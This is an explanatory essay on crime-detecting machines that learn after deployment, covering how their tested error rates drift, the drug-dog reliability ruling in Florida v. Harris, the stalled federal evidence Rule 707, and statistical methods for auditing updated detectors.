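# Machines That Learn After Deployment: When a Crime Detector's Tested Error Rate Stops Describing It

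## The learning robot and what its test result says

A crime detector is a machine that observes people or places and raises an alert when it classes something as an offence. The usual argument for deploying one rests on a test done beforehand, in which someone runs the machine on cases with known answers and counts its mistakes. Police rely on that count whenever they act on an alert by stopping a person, opening a bag or applying for a warrant. In the United States, such acts fall under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures and generally requires grounds for suspecting the particular person. Rich (2016), in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment*, uses the name "automated suspicion algorithms" for programs that apply machine learning to government data to pick out likely offenders. Rich argues that these programs intrude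 on a step of the legal analysis that only humans used to perform.

A test measures a machine's error rate at the time of the test. Some machines keep learning from what they encounter in service, so the measured rate may describe a version no longer in use. Drug dogs raised an older form of this problem because they too are tested before they start work and keep learning afterwards. How much the change matters depends on which errors one counts.

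### A patrol robot and its numbers

Suppose a city wants a robot to watch a public square and alert an officer when it detects an offence such as theft or drug dealing. The maker tests the robot on 2,000 innocent people, and it flags 20 of them. Its false-alarm rate, the share of innocent people it flags, is therefore 1%. The maker also has actors stage 200 offences, and the robot flags 180 of them. Its detection rate, the share of offences it flags, is therefore 90%.

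Once deployed, the robot watches 10,000 people, 50 of whom are offending, so the base rate (the share of everyone observed who is really involved in an offence) is 0.5%. The robot flags 90% of the 50 offenders, or 45 people. It also flags 1% of the 9,950 innocent people, or about 100. So 45 of roughly 145 alerts are right, or 31%. This share is the alert precision, and it is the number an officer needs when deciding what to do about someone the robot has just flagged.

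In the test the same robot produced 180 right alerts and 20 wrong ones, a precision of 90%. Nothing about the robot changed on the way from the test to the square. One person in eleven was an offender in the test, against one in 200 in the square. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the relation is

alert precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

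When *b* is small, the share of alerts that are wrong depends mostly on *f*, because the wrong alerts come from a pool of 9,950 people and the right ones from a pool of 50.

Now suppose that the robot learns in service, and that after some months its false-alarm rate is 3% and its detection rate 95%. Chance in the original test is unlikely to explain the rise in false alarms, since 20 false alarms in 2,000 fit a true rate of roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. The robot now catches 47 or 48 of the 50 offenders instead of 45, so a police chief who counted only the offenders caught would see an improvement. But it also flags about 299 innocent people instead of 100, which is about 80 more for each additional offender caught. Alert precision falls to about 14%, so an officer answering an alert would now find an offender about one time in seven, down from nearly one in three.

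So "the error rate" is several numbers, and learning can raise some while lowering others. Combining them into one overall rate is even more misleading. The robot as tested gives a wrong verdict on about 105 of the 10,000 people in the square, an overall error rate of about 1%. A machine that never raised an alert would be wrong about 50 people, or 0.5%, which is about half the robot's error rate.

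Legal papers sometimes use a single accuracy figure. Berman's *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* opens with a computer model, "80 percent accurate", that predicts that a certain car is carrying drugs, and asks whether the prediction gives police probable cause to search it. The round number is adequate for Berman's purpose, which is to ask whether a statistical likelihood can ever count as suspicion of an individual. But it is ambiguous for an officer at the roadside. It could be the alert precision, meaning that 80% of flagged cars carry drugs. It could also mean that the model classifies 80% of clean cars and 80% of drug-carrying cars correctly. In that case, if one car in 200 carries drugs, only about 2% of flagged cars do.

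### What learning can repair

Learning made the robot worse in the example so far, but learning can also reduce its errors. No test crowd of 2,000 includes every kind of innocent person, and actors do not behave quite like thieves. Suppose the test crowd included no food couriers, who wait in doorways and hand packages to strangers. If 100 couriers are among the 9,950 innocent people who cross the square and the robot flags half of them, it adds about 50 wrong alerts, and its real false-alarm rate is 1.5% from the first day. A robot that cannot learn will keep making these mistakes. One that learns from the officers' dismissals may stop making them, which would bring its false-alarm rate down to 1%. The test result would then describe the changed robot better than the version that was tested.

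This is a serious argument for learning, and it means we can't treat every departure from the tested version as damage. But it depends on the robot learning the right lesson. After fifty dismissed alerts about couriers, a robot might learn to ignore couriers, or to ignore anyone who hands over a small package, including drug dealers. Either lesson would reduce the number of wrong alerts, and officers who looked only at the alerts would have trouble telling which one the robot had learned. The table compares these possibilities with the original figures, and all of its rows are calculated for the imaginary square of 10,000 people.

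| Situation | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Alert precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot as tested, 50 offenders | 1% | 90% | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| After learning to alert more readily | 3% | 95% | 47–48 | about 299 | 14% |
| After learning to avoid half its false alarms | 0.5% | 90% | 45 | about 50 | 47% |
| The same, but also overlooking more offences | 0.5% | 70% | 35 | about 50 | 41% |
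| Robot as tested, only 25 offenders | 1% | 90% | 22–23 | about 100 | 18% |

In the fourth row, alert precision is higher than in the test version, but the robot misses 15 offenders instead of five. A police force that judged the robot by its alert precision would think it had improved.

### Locked systems, adaptive systems and release updates

Whether this can happen depends on how the machine is built. A locked system does not change between releases, so during that time it treats the same input the same way. An adaptive system changes its own behaviour while in service by learning from experience. A release update is a change the maker prepares away from the field and then installs.

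A release update can also use data from the field, as when the maker collects months of recordings from the square, retrains the robot on them and sends out the result. The robot has then "learned from experience" in the everyday sense, but a finished version exists before anyone installs it, so testers can first try it on the same 2,000 innocent people and 200 staged offences. An adaptive system has no such pause between versions unless someone builds one in.

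Oversight is a problem even when a robot changes only through release updates. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, considers a case in which a robot falsely flags someone as suspicious and its operators then reprogram it and return it to the street. EFF calls this little comfort to the person flagged and asks who will review the changes. Review is harder still for an adaptive system, because there may be no list of changes to check.

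Learning in service can alter four parts of a detector, and they affect the error rates differently.

The parameters are the numbers inside the model that turn an image or a sound into a suspicion score. When they change, everyone's score can change, and the two rates can move in any combination. Changing the parameters is how a robot can improve both rates at once, but it is also the kind of change whose results are hardest to predict.

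The alert threshold is the score at which the robot raises an alert. Suppose it scores each passer-by from 0 to 100 and alerts at 80. If it lowers the threshold to 70, it still flags everyone it would have flagged before, and also flags those who score between 70 and 80, so neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate can fall. A lower threshold could therefore raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3% and the detection rate from 90% to 95% without any improvement in the robot's ability to tell offenders from other people.

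Stored memory is whatever the robot keeps from past encounters and consults later, such as faces, places or descriptions of earlier incidents. A robot might raise the score of anyone who resembles a person arrested recently. The same passer-by could then go unnoticed on Monday and set off an alert on Friday, even though none of the model's parameters had changed. A maker's assurance that the model is frozen therefore doesn't establish that the whole system is locked.

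Procedures are the steps the robot follows around its judgement, such as where it patrols, how long it watches, and whether it takes a second look from another angle before alerting. A second look may remove many false alarms. A new patrol route changes who passes in front of the camera, so it can also change the base rate.

Learning is also different from unpredictability. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, describes police robots as unpredictable by design, partly because code from different developers interacts and partly because engineers train some systems towards goals instead of instructing them in each task. A locked robot can be unpredictable for the same reasons. Even if nobody can predict how it will classify a particular man with a suitcase, its false-alarm rate over 10,000 similar people can stay the same from year to year.

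### Two kinds of drift

A locked robot can still get worse or better because the square around it changes. People may wear hoods and heavy coats in winter, a market may open, or thieves may find another method. Environment drift is a change in error caused by a change in the people, places or conduct observed, and it affects both locked and adaptive systems. Learning drift is a change in error, for better or worse, caused by the machine's own learning.

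The last row of the table shows the simplest case of environment drift. The number of offenders halves, the robot stays the same, and alert precision drops from 31% to 18%, even though both rates measured in the test are still correct. More often, the innocent crowd changes too, which changes the false-alarm rate.

Separating the two kinds of drift requires a frozen copy, which is the tested version kept unchanged and run beside the learning version on the same people. Suppose that by January the frozen copy flags 2% of innocent people and the learning version flags 1.5%. The tested rate was 1%, so winter has added one percentage point and learning has removed half a point, which together account for the whole change. Someone who saw only the rise from 1% to 1.5% would probably blame the learning, even though it had made the rise smaller. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and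 overlook harm from learning, because a learning robot whose false-alarm rate stays at 1% may be getting worse in a square that has become easier to watch.

The comparison is hard to run because counting false alarms requires knowing who was innocent, and counting missed offences requires knowing about offenders whom nobody stopped. Officers usually find out the truth only about people the robot flagged, a gap in the feedback known as selective labels. Learned procedures cause another problem. If the learning version decides where the robot goes, the frozen copy gets data only from that route, and the comparison will miss whatever the old patrol route would have shown.

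### The police robot in legal writing

The idea of a learning police robot has more than one source. Joh (2016), in *Policing Police Robots*, expected that at least some future police robots would be artificially intelligent machines able to use legitimate force against people, and noted that nobody had yet systematically worked out how law and democratic norms should guide their use. Reid (2017), in *Rethinking the Fourth Amendment in the Age of Supercomputers*, gives the fullest description. He imagines "Officer Joe Roboto", a humanoid robot that patrols with a human partner and runs on software like IBM's Watson, the question-answering system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011. When a neighbour complains of a smell of marijuana, Joe obtains the utility bills of five houses within minutes, applies electronically for a warrant to use a thermal camera, and then identifies visitors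 by their faces and number plates.

Joe also learns. Reid suggests that, because it has no ego, it might admit mistakes and learn from them more readily than a human officer. Its initial programming could not prepare it for every encounter, so it "needs experience just like any novice human officer". Reid is wary of where such experience may lead, and gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that the company shut down soon after release because users got it to produce racist messages. Tay is weaker evidence about learning than it seems, because by Reid's own account the users exploited a "repeat after me" function, and a machine can repeat a sentence without learning anything from it.

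At the end of the article, Reid proposes that a public board of neutral experts evaluate the robot's effectiveness, error rate and compliance with the Fourth Amendment before allowing it into operation. But the robot also needs experience in the field, and Reid does not ask whether the error rate measured by the board would still be accurate after that experience.

Later writers envision more robots on the street with fewer people supervising them. According to Isaacs and colleagues, Simmons (2020) predicts in *Terry in the Age of Automated Police Officers* that a single officer could supervise dozens of robots. If wrong alerts rose from 100 to 299 for every 10,000 people observed, that officer would have little time to notice the increase.

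Real patrol robots are much simpler than Joe. Reid, relying on press coverage, reports that the Knightscope K5, a security robot that roams malls and corporate campuses, can learn to distinguish suspicious activities from normal ones. In a more recent survey, Isaacs and colleagues describe robots whose software detects predefined events, such as an open window or a person in a restricted area. They note that robots do not yet stop people on their own. If the software only matches a fixed list of events, as that description suggests, it is a locked system.

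Good test figures are scarce even for these machines. Knightscope claimed that its K5 robots in Huntington Park, California, reduced calls for service by 10%, crime reports by 46% and citations by 68%, and increased arrests by 27%. None of these figures is a false-alarm rate or a detection rate. Isaacs and colleagues advise taking them "with a large grain of salt", since the local police chief admitted that there were few examples of arrests made because of the robot. They want rigorous independent assessment before anyone accepts such claims.

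## How courts treat earlier tests of drug dogs and machines

The drug dog is the closest thing American law has to a learning patrol robot. Trainers teach it to respond to certain odours, an examiner may certify it, and then it starts work at traffic stops. It keeps learning on the job from its handler, who rewards some alerts and not others. The handler also gives cues, often without meaning to, by slowing down beside one car or staring at one door. A drug dog is therefore an adaptive system, and nobody can stop it from learning once it is in use.

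What the dog learns depends partly on what the handler rewards. If it gets its toy only after a search that turns up drugs, it may alert more selectively. If it gets the toy after every alert, it has no reason to hold back and may begin to alert more readily, much as a robot does when someone lowers its alert threshold. It may also learn that rewards come most often at cars the handler already suspects. Its alert would then look like independent confirmation but give the officer no new information.

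### Florida v. Harris

In *Florida v. Harris*, the US Supreme Court considered how much proof of a dog's reliability the police need. On 24 June 2006 William Wheetley, a canine officer in Liberty County, Florida, stopped Clayton Harris for expired tags. Courthouse News reports that Wheetley brought out Aldo, a German shepherd, whose sniff led to methamphetamine ingredients in Harris's vehicle. Police stopped Harris again two months later. Aldo alerted again, but the search turned up no drugs, according to HeraldNet's *Drug dogs meet ‘sniff test,’ justices rule*.

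Harris asked the courts to exclude the evidence from the first search, arguing that Aldo's alert had not given Wheetley probable cause, a reasonable basis for thinking that a search will find evidence of a crime. As UNC School of Government's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause* recounts, the defence pointed out that Aldo's certification had expired and that he had alerted twice to a vehicle with no narcotics in it. Wheetley replied that the dog had probably smelled residual methamphetamine odour.

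Wheetley also admitted that he had not kept complete records of Aldo's work in the field. CaseBriefsCo's *Florida v. Harris* adds that the certification had lapsed the year before the first stop and that the state kept records only of alerts that led to arrests. Nobody can calculate alert precision from such records, because 18 recorded successes could come from 20 alerts or from 200.

The trial court refused to exclude the evidence. Harris pleaded no contest and appealed, and an intermediate court rejected his appeal. In 2011 the Florida Supreme Court ruled for him. It noted that Florida had no standard for training or certifying drug dogs, and held that proof of training and certification was not enough. The police would also have to produce the dog's field performance records, an explanation of those records, and evidence of the handler's experience and training.

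The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on 19 February 2013. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a finding of reliability could not depend on "multiple, independent evidentiary requirements". According to SCOTUSblog's summary of *Florida v. Harris*, a dog's alert can provide probable cause if the police show that the dog performed satisfactorily in a certification or training programme, and the defendant may challenge that showing.

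Because the holding covers training as well as certification, the state could rely on Aldo's training records even though his certificate had expired. The Court found that the records established his reliability and that Harris had failed to undermine them. A certificate records how a dog performed on one occasion, while regular exercises with hidden drugs test the dog as it is now, provided that someone records the misses and false alerts. The equivalent for a patrol robot that learns would be staged offences at regular intervals after deployment. If its maker could produce only the test from before deployment, that evidence would be closer to Aldo's old certificate.

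### Why the Court preferred controlled tests

The Court objected to field records because they measure both kinds of error inaccurately. When a dog fails to alert to a car containing drugs, the officer usually has no reason to search it, so the miss goes unrecorded. When a dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the dog may still have smelled drugs that were well hidden or had recently been in the car. A tester who has hidden the drugs knows which cars contain them. *Amicus Briefs*, a page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which filed a brief in the case, quotes the Court's conclusion that the better measure comes "away from the field, in controlled testing environments".

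The point about missed drugs is strong, and it applies to a robot as much as to a dog. The point about residual odour is weaker, because a dog can smell drugs correctly and the search can still find nothing. Suppose a dog alerts 100 times, the officer finds drugs 45 times, and in another 30 cases the dog has correctly smelled drugs that are no longer there. The dog was right about the odour 75 times, but someone deciding whether to search the next car needs to know that 55 of the 100 searches found nothing. A controlled test that uses only clean cars and cars with hidden drugs has no cases of residual odour, so it will make the dog look more useful than it is on the road.

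A robot's maker can make the same excuse. If the robot flags a man who has stolen nothing, the maker can say that he intended to steal something but changed his mind when he saw the officer. Sometimes this will be true. But a maker who can use this explanation freely can dismiss almost any false alarm, and the field record then shows nothing about the robot's accuracy.

Controlled tests can also mislead if the handler knows where the drugs are. A dog that has learned to read its handler will then score well by following the handler's cues, and the score won't carry over to a roadside where the handler is guessing. Testers can prevent this by keeping the location from the handler and from anyone close enough for the dog or handler to watch.

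### What dog studies can measure

Unlike certification or field records, an experiment can isolate the handler's influence. The researcher leads handlers to expect drugs in certain places, though there are none anywhere, and compares the alerts in those places with the alerts elsewhere. Every alert is therefore wrong, so nobody has to argue about whether the dog smelled something real. Lit and colleagues' 2011 experiment on handler beliefs addresses the question of handler influence. Such evidence helps show whether an alert is independent of the officer's suspicion, but it can't supply the error rate at traffic stops, where some cars do contain drugs and handlers' suspicions are sometimes right.

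Field figures, such as those the *Chicago Tribune* published in 2011, describe dogs at work. The share of alerts that lead to a find, called the alert precision, depends on the base rate as well as on the dog. If that share is lower for one group of drivers, those drivers may carry drugs less often, or the handler may suspect them more readily and the dog may respond to that suspicion.

People often respond to poor field figures by saying that human police judgement is no more accurate. If so, that is a good argument against banning dogs and leaving officers to act on hunches. It is less persuasive when the dog's alert is added to an officer's hunch. Suppose an officer's suspicions are right one time in five, and his dog has learned to alert at whatever car he suspects. After an alert, the chance of finding drugs is still one in five, but a court now hears about both the suspicion and a trained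 dog that agreed with it. Comparing dogs with officers also doesn't show whether an old test still describes the dog, because a detector can be more accurate than a police officer but considerably less accurate than its certificate indicates.

### Rich's case for field records

Rich argues in his 2016 article that automated suspicion algorithms need field data even if dogs do not. A program that has learned to recognise offenders by their conduct may become less reliable as methods of crime change, and only field records would reveal the decline.

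The contrast with dogs is plausible, but the difference is one of degree. Cocaine smells much the same from one year to the next, so a dog's task is fairly stable. But smugglers can repackage the cocaine, and a dog can pick up bad habits from its handler. Rich's argument therefore also counts to some extent against the Court's treatment of dogs.

Rich also expects automated suspicion algorithms to improve with experience, which is compatible with his demand for field records. An old test understates a program's reliability if the program has since improved, and overstates it if criminals have changed their methods faster than the program has adapted. A court that has only the old test can't tell which has happened.

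The table shows how much a court could learn from the field record of an imaginary program that picks out cars likely to contain drugs. In its original test, the program had a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Each row covers 1,000 cars.

| Situation | Cars with drugs | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Cars with drugs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
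| Program performs as tested | 20 | 18 | about 20 | just under half | 2 |
| Smugglers change their methods and the detection rate falls to 50% | 20 | 10 | about 20 | about a third | 10 |
| Program performs as tested, but fewer people smuggle | 11 | about 10 | about 20 | about a third | 1 |

Rich is right that the field record contains a warning here. The share of correct alerts drops from nearly half to a third, which the old test could not have shown. (Over only 1,000 cars, chance could produce a drop of this size, so the police would need records covering several thousand.) But the warning is ambiguous, because the field record is the same in the second and third rows, about 30 alerts and 10 finds, even though the program misses half the smugglers in one and works as well as ever in the other.

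A new controlled test could distinguish the two cases, since the program would find only about half of the hidden drugs in one and 90% in the other, but only if the testers knew the smugglers' new methods. If the testers hid the drugs the way smugglers used to, the program would again find 90% and pass. This is the best argument for Rich's side, because even a new controlled test can be out of date unless someone learns from the field what offenders are now doing and builds it into the test.

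Records of alerts, however complete, still can't resolve the Court's objection about missed offences. One direct remedy would be to check a random sample of unflagged cars, but for hidden drugs that would mean searching drivers whom nobody suspects, which the Fourth Amendment generally forbids. Missed thefts are easier to find because victims report many thefts, so police could compare those reports with the robot's alerts to find at least some of what it missed.

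So the Court and Rich each identify a defect in the evidence the other prefers. For a detector that changes, a sensible court would ask for recent controlled tests to measure the two error rates, and for complete field records to look for signs that those tests may no longer describe the detector. *Harris* partly allows for this by letting defendants challenge the evidence of reliability, but it largely leaves them to find the problem themselves.

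### Devices that change themselves

Dogs fit awkwardly into the law on machine evidence, which developed around instruments such as breathalysers and radar guns. *AI-Based Evidence in Criminal Trials?* (Gless, Lederer and Weigend, 2024) compares how the United States and Germany treat data from devices and divides those devices into three types.

Type 1 devices collect and store data under fixed rules, as when a car records its speed. Type 2 devices have learned from data how to do a particular task and draw conclusions, as when a system infers from a driver's steering and eyelids that he is drowsy. Type 3 devices also modify their own operations from experience, and the article calls only these "Artificial Intelligence devices". Its examples include self-driving cars and some face-recognition systems that can adapt and optimise their own code. A patrol robot that learns in service would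 be a Type 3 device. If it changed only when its maker installed a release update, it would be Type 2, even though machine learning produced it.

A court can't tell a device's type from its purpose, because face recognition is listed as an example of both Type 2 and Type 3. The court would have to find out whether the particular product changes itself between releases.

Gless and colleagues say that anyone offering device evidence has to establish the data's accuracy and its reliability, meaning how far a result can be expected to recur under equal circumstances. An expert can check the reliability of a locked system fairly easily by feeding the same video into the same version and seeing whether it raises the same alert. With a Type 3 device, the expert may no longer have the same machine. If the robot raised an alert in March and the expert examines it in September, a different result might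 mean that the March alert was a fluke, or that six months of learning have changed the robot. A matching result is not conclusive either, because the robot may have been wrong in March and since learned to make that mistake consistently.

The article also describes a problem that can arise even when a machine does not learn after deployment. In 2016 Swiss media reported on a politician whose car had repeatedly warned him about driving errors related to fatigue before he caused a crash that injured a 17-year-old. He accepted a penalty order for causing bodily harm through negligent driving. The drowsiness system was meant to prevent accidents, and a manufacturer worried about liability may set such a system to sound at the first sign of tiredness. A false alarm does little harm when the only consequence is a beep, but much more when a prosecutor uses the beep as evidence. Gless and colleagues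 call this change of use "function creep".

Learning after deployment can also produce the same result. Suppose a shopping centre uses a patrol robot to decide where to send a guard, and the robot learns to alert readily because a wasted walk across the car park does no harm. If police then start using its alerts to stop people, the alert threshold it learned will be too low for that purpose, and a test done before deployment won't reveal the problem.

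Gless and colleagues conclude that American law could improve by borrowing from how German courts handle expert testimony. In Germany's inquisitorial system, the court leads the factual inquiry and ordinarily appoints the expert. A court-appointed expert would help a defendant who can't afford to hire someone to examine a robot, but would not solve the problem of the missing March version, because that expert needs a preserved copy as much as a defence expert does.

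### Proposed Rule 707

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. This requirement covers any AI tool the expert relies on. The problem is that an officer who isn't testifying as an expert might tell the jury that the robot identified the defendant as the thief, without knowing how it reached that result. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes in an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

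The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would apply Rule 702's reliability standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if that evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the draft was approved for public comment in June 2025, with a comment period from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026.

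The term "machine conveyance" comes from *Machine Testimony*, a 2017 article by Andrea Roth of the University of California, Berkeley, an influential commentator. Gless and colleagues apply the term to the Swiss car's drowsiness warnings because the warnings worked much like incriminating statements. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Roth proposed that Rule 707 cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead of "machine-generated evidence". Her wording would focus the rule on the step that needs testing. A jury can judge a robot's video of a man handing over a package by watching it, but a jury that hears only that the robot classified the handover as a drug deal has no way to assess that conclusion.

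Some critics feared that Rule 707 would make it easier to introduce AI evidence without a human expert. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". She seems to be right, since the committee drafted the rule because Rule 702 does not clearly apply when nobody calls an expert.

Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, describes the outcome of the consultation in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). A few commentators thought it was too early for a rule because there was no problem yet to address. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. They disagreed about whether an expert should always be necessary or unbiased validation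 tests might sometimes be enough.

The committee then rewrote the draft to cover "artificial intelligence", which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. The draft would therefore cover both locked and adaptive detectors. It ordinarily requires an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. It also requires reasonable notice to the other side.

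The redraft has no specific requirement about changes after testing. A defendant would have to use its general requirement that the evidence reflect "a reliable application of the principles and methods to the facts of the case", which is probably broad enough to cover them. If the prosecution relies on a January validation test for a July alert, the defence can argue that the test concerned a different version and that nobody has shown the July version to be reliable. Whether a judge would accept this argument may depend on how well the expert understands what changed in between.

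The question is hypothetical for now. In May 2026 the committee recommended no action on Rule 707 and planned further study, and in June the Standing Committee, which oversees the committee, sent the rule back for revision. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule, in any form, was more than three years from taking effect. At expert panels on 15 October, participants still had trouble distinguishing "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Bellin goes further, writing in the abstract that the proposal did not survive its public comment period.

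Reviving Rule 707 would not settle the question in *Harris*, because the rule concerns evidence presented at trial. Whether an alert justified a search is a preliminary question for the judge, and Furman notes that judges are ordinarily not bound by the rules of admissibility when deciding such questions. A robot's alert could therefore be inadmissible at trial and still help to justify the search that produced the rest of the prosecution's case.

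### What a defendant would need to obtain

Under *Harris*, a defendant "must have an opportunity to challenge" the evidence of reliability, as EPIC quotes the Court. For a dog, that can mean cross-examining the handler about the dog's training and the handler's own behavior beside the car. Furman points out that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A defendant challenging a learning robot would have to use documents and copies of the software, and would need at least the following:

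- **The version.** This means everything that determined the robot's behaviour when it raised the alert, including its parameters, alert threshold, stored memory and procedures. A product name or release number would identify a locked system, but two adaptive robots that left the factory with the same release may behave differently after a month in different squares. The defence would also need to know which version underwent the test. If both copies exist, an expert can run them on the same recording and find out whether the tested robot would have flagged the defendant at all.

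- **The change log.** This is a dated record of what changed between the test and the alert, and of the experience that caused it. It might show that the robot lowered its threshold two days before it flagged the defendant, or that it stored the defendant's face after an earlier encounter that came to nothing. For changes to the parameters a log may be less informative, because a list of a million altered numbers doesn't explain anything. Test results from before and after each batch of changes would be more useful there.

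- **The field results.** These should cover every alert and what officers found afterwards, along with the number of people the robot observed. The defence would need results from the period when the robot was running the version in question, or one close to it, since a good average over two years can hide a bad last month. Reports of offences that the robot overlooked belong here too.

The police may not have all of this. If the maker never saved a copy of the robot as it was on the day of the alert, no court order can recover it, and the defence has only the test of an earlier version and whatever the log contains. The maker may also refuse to hand over what it has. Gless and colleagues note that a trade secret privilege may restrict the examination of a device's code. The notice provision in the redrafted Rule 707 would be of limited help, because it requires a party to announce that it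 will offer the evidence but does not mention logs or earlier versions.

Ordinary police record-keeping would cause some of the gaps. In Harris's case, the state had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests. If a police force kept its robot's records the same way, they would not show a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%.

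## What statistics can guarantee about a machine that changes

The patrol robot's 20 false alarms in 2,000 give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 1.5% for its true false-alarm rate. The 95% means that if testers repeated the test many times with fresh crowds, at least 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. The interval for the detection rate is wider, about 85% to 94%, because the test included only 200 staged offences.

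These intervals apply to the robot in the square only if it is the same machine that was tested, the people there resemble the people in the test, and the test verdicts were independent. Independence is the easiest condition to overlook. Suppose the 2,000 people came as 200 groups of ten friends who dressed and moved alike, so that the robot flagged either all of a group or none of it. The testers then have 200 independent results, not 2,000, and two flagged groups out of 200 give an interval of roughly 0.1% to 3.6%.

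The interval covers only sampling error, meaning the luck of which people took part. It does not widen when the robot learns or when winter comes. A bigger test, with 2,000 false alarms among 200,000 people, would shrink the interval to about 0.96% to 1.04%, but it would still describe the robot as it was on the day of the test.

### Splitting a change in the error rate

Suppose the robot's false-alarm rate has risen since the test. Let *K*₀ be the rate of the tested version in the test, *K* the rate the frozen copy of that version would have in the square today, and *L* the rate of the learned robot in the square today. Adding and subtracting *K* gives

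*L* − *K*₀ = (*L* − *K*) + (*K* − *K*₀).

The first bracket is learning drift, since it compares two versions of the detector on the same people. The second is environment drift, since it compares one version on two different groups of people. The equation holds for any values, so using it requires only the assumption that *K* can be measured.

Suppose the detector's error rate has risen from 1% in testing to 3% today. If a frozen copy of the tested version would have an error rate of 2% today, the environment added one percentage point and learning added another. If the frozen copy would have an error rate of 4%, the environment added three points and learning took one away. The police would see 3% in both cases, but they should consider going back to the tested version only in the first, because in the second that would raise the error rate to 4%.

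Running both versions on today's crowd matters because the original test crowd of 2,000 people contained no couriers. A robot that had learned to leave couriers alone would show no improvement if an auditor ran it on the test crowd.

The split is less informative about causes when the robot changes the crowd. If it starts to flag people with large rucksacks, people may leave their rucksacks at home, and the frozen copy's rate will change too. The equation counts this as environment drift, even though the robot's learning caused it. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) covers machines that influence the population they judge, and its proof uses the same step of adding and subtracting a term. The error of a new threshold on the crowd it will produce equals its error on the existing crowd plus the change caused by the crowd's response. The guarantee requires a limit on how strongly people respond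 to a given change in the threshold, and the robot's original test provides no information about that.

### A limit from counting changed verdicts

If we run the old and new versions on the same innocent people, the false-alarm rate cannot change by more than the share of those people whose verdict changed. Suppose the new version flags 60 people whom the old one passed, and passes 40 whom the old one flagged. Then 100 verdicts have changed, but the number of false alarms has risen by only 20. In general, if *a* people are newly flagged and *c* are newly passed, the number of false alarms changes by *a* − *c*, which can never be larger in size than *a* + *c*.

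A machine's accuracy can't change by more than the share of its verdicts that change, but many verdicts can change with little effect on accuracy. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two models that are 90% and 91% accurate, which may disagree on as little as 1% of cases or as much as 19%.

Now suppose the robot goes through thirty updates, each of which changes at most 0.1% of its verdicts on innocent people, or about ten of the 9,950 in the square. Together, the updates can raise the false-alarm rate by at most three percentage points, so a rate of 1% could quadruple to 4%. (If the true rate at testing was 1.5%, the top of its interval, the limit is 4.5%.) The actual change may be much smaller, because later updates can undo earlier ones, so it is better to compare the thirtieth version directly with the frozen copy than to add up thirty comparisons.

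An auditor can apply this bound without finding out who was innocent. If ten verdicts change among 10,000 people, at most ten of those changes can involve innocent people. But the same count barely limits how far the detection rate can fall, because there are only 50 offenders. If all ten changes involved offenders, the detection rate could fall from 90% to 70% in one update. Thirty updates allow 300 changed verdicts, six times the number of offenders, so the bound then places no limit on the change in the detection rate.

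In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) proves a general form of the bound and builds an auditing method on it. The old and updated versions run on the same live cases. If they disagree rarely enough, the method certifies the update without anyone checking the true answers. Otherwise people check a sample of the disagreements, since cases on which the versions agree add nothing to the difference between their error rates. In replayed trials on 785 pairs of models, 56% of the harmless updates needed no checking. When checking was needed, the median number of cases checked was 327, compared with 2,906 for a method that checked cases regardless of agreement.

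These classifiers sorted text, documents and images whose correct labels were already known. The robot's labels would be selective, so the truth would be missing for many of the cases where the two versions disagree, namely the people whom the new version passed.

Balachandran also found that the amount of disagreement cannot be used to rank updates by harm. One compression technique in the trials barely affected accuracy, while another that an engineer might think equally safe lowered it by a median of 14 percentage points. The certificate depends on the cases continuing to come from one population. When the population changed, there was no longer a fixed difference to certify. Intervals meant to fail at most 5% of the time failed 6.4% of the time under gradual drift and 15.9% under sudden bursts. Restarting the calculation on recent data lowered the failure rate under bursts to 6.5%.

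### Regret bounds

The changed-verdict bound accounts only for the harm that learning might do. Online learning theory covers programs that make a decision, find out the result and adjust. Some of these programs provably do well on any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an adversary. The usual guarantee limits regret, which is how many more mistakes the program makes than the best single strategy on a list, picked with hindsight.

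*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) states the standard result that a learner with *m* strategies can keep its expected regret over *T* rounds to at most √(2*T* log *m*). To do this, the learner has to choose partly at random. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) shows that an adversary who can predict the learner's choice between two strategies can make it wrong in every round, while the better strategy is wrong in at most half of them.

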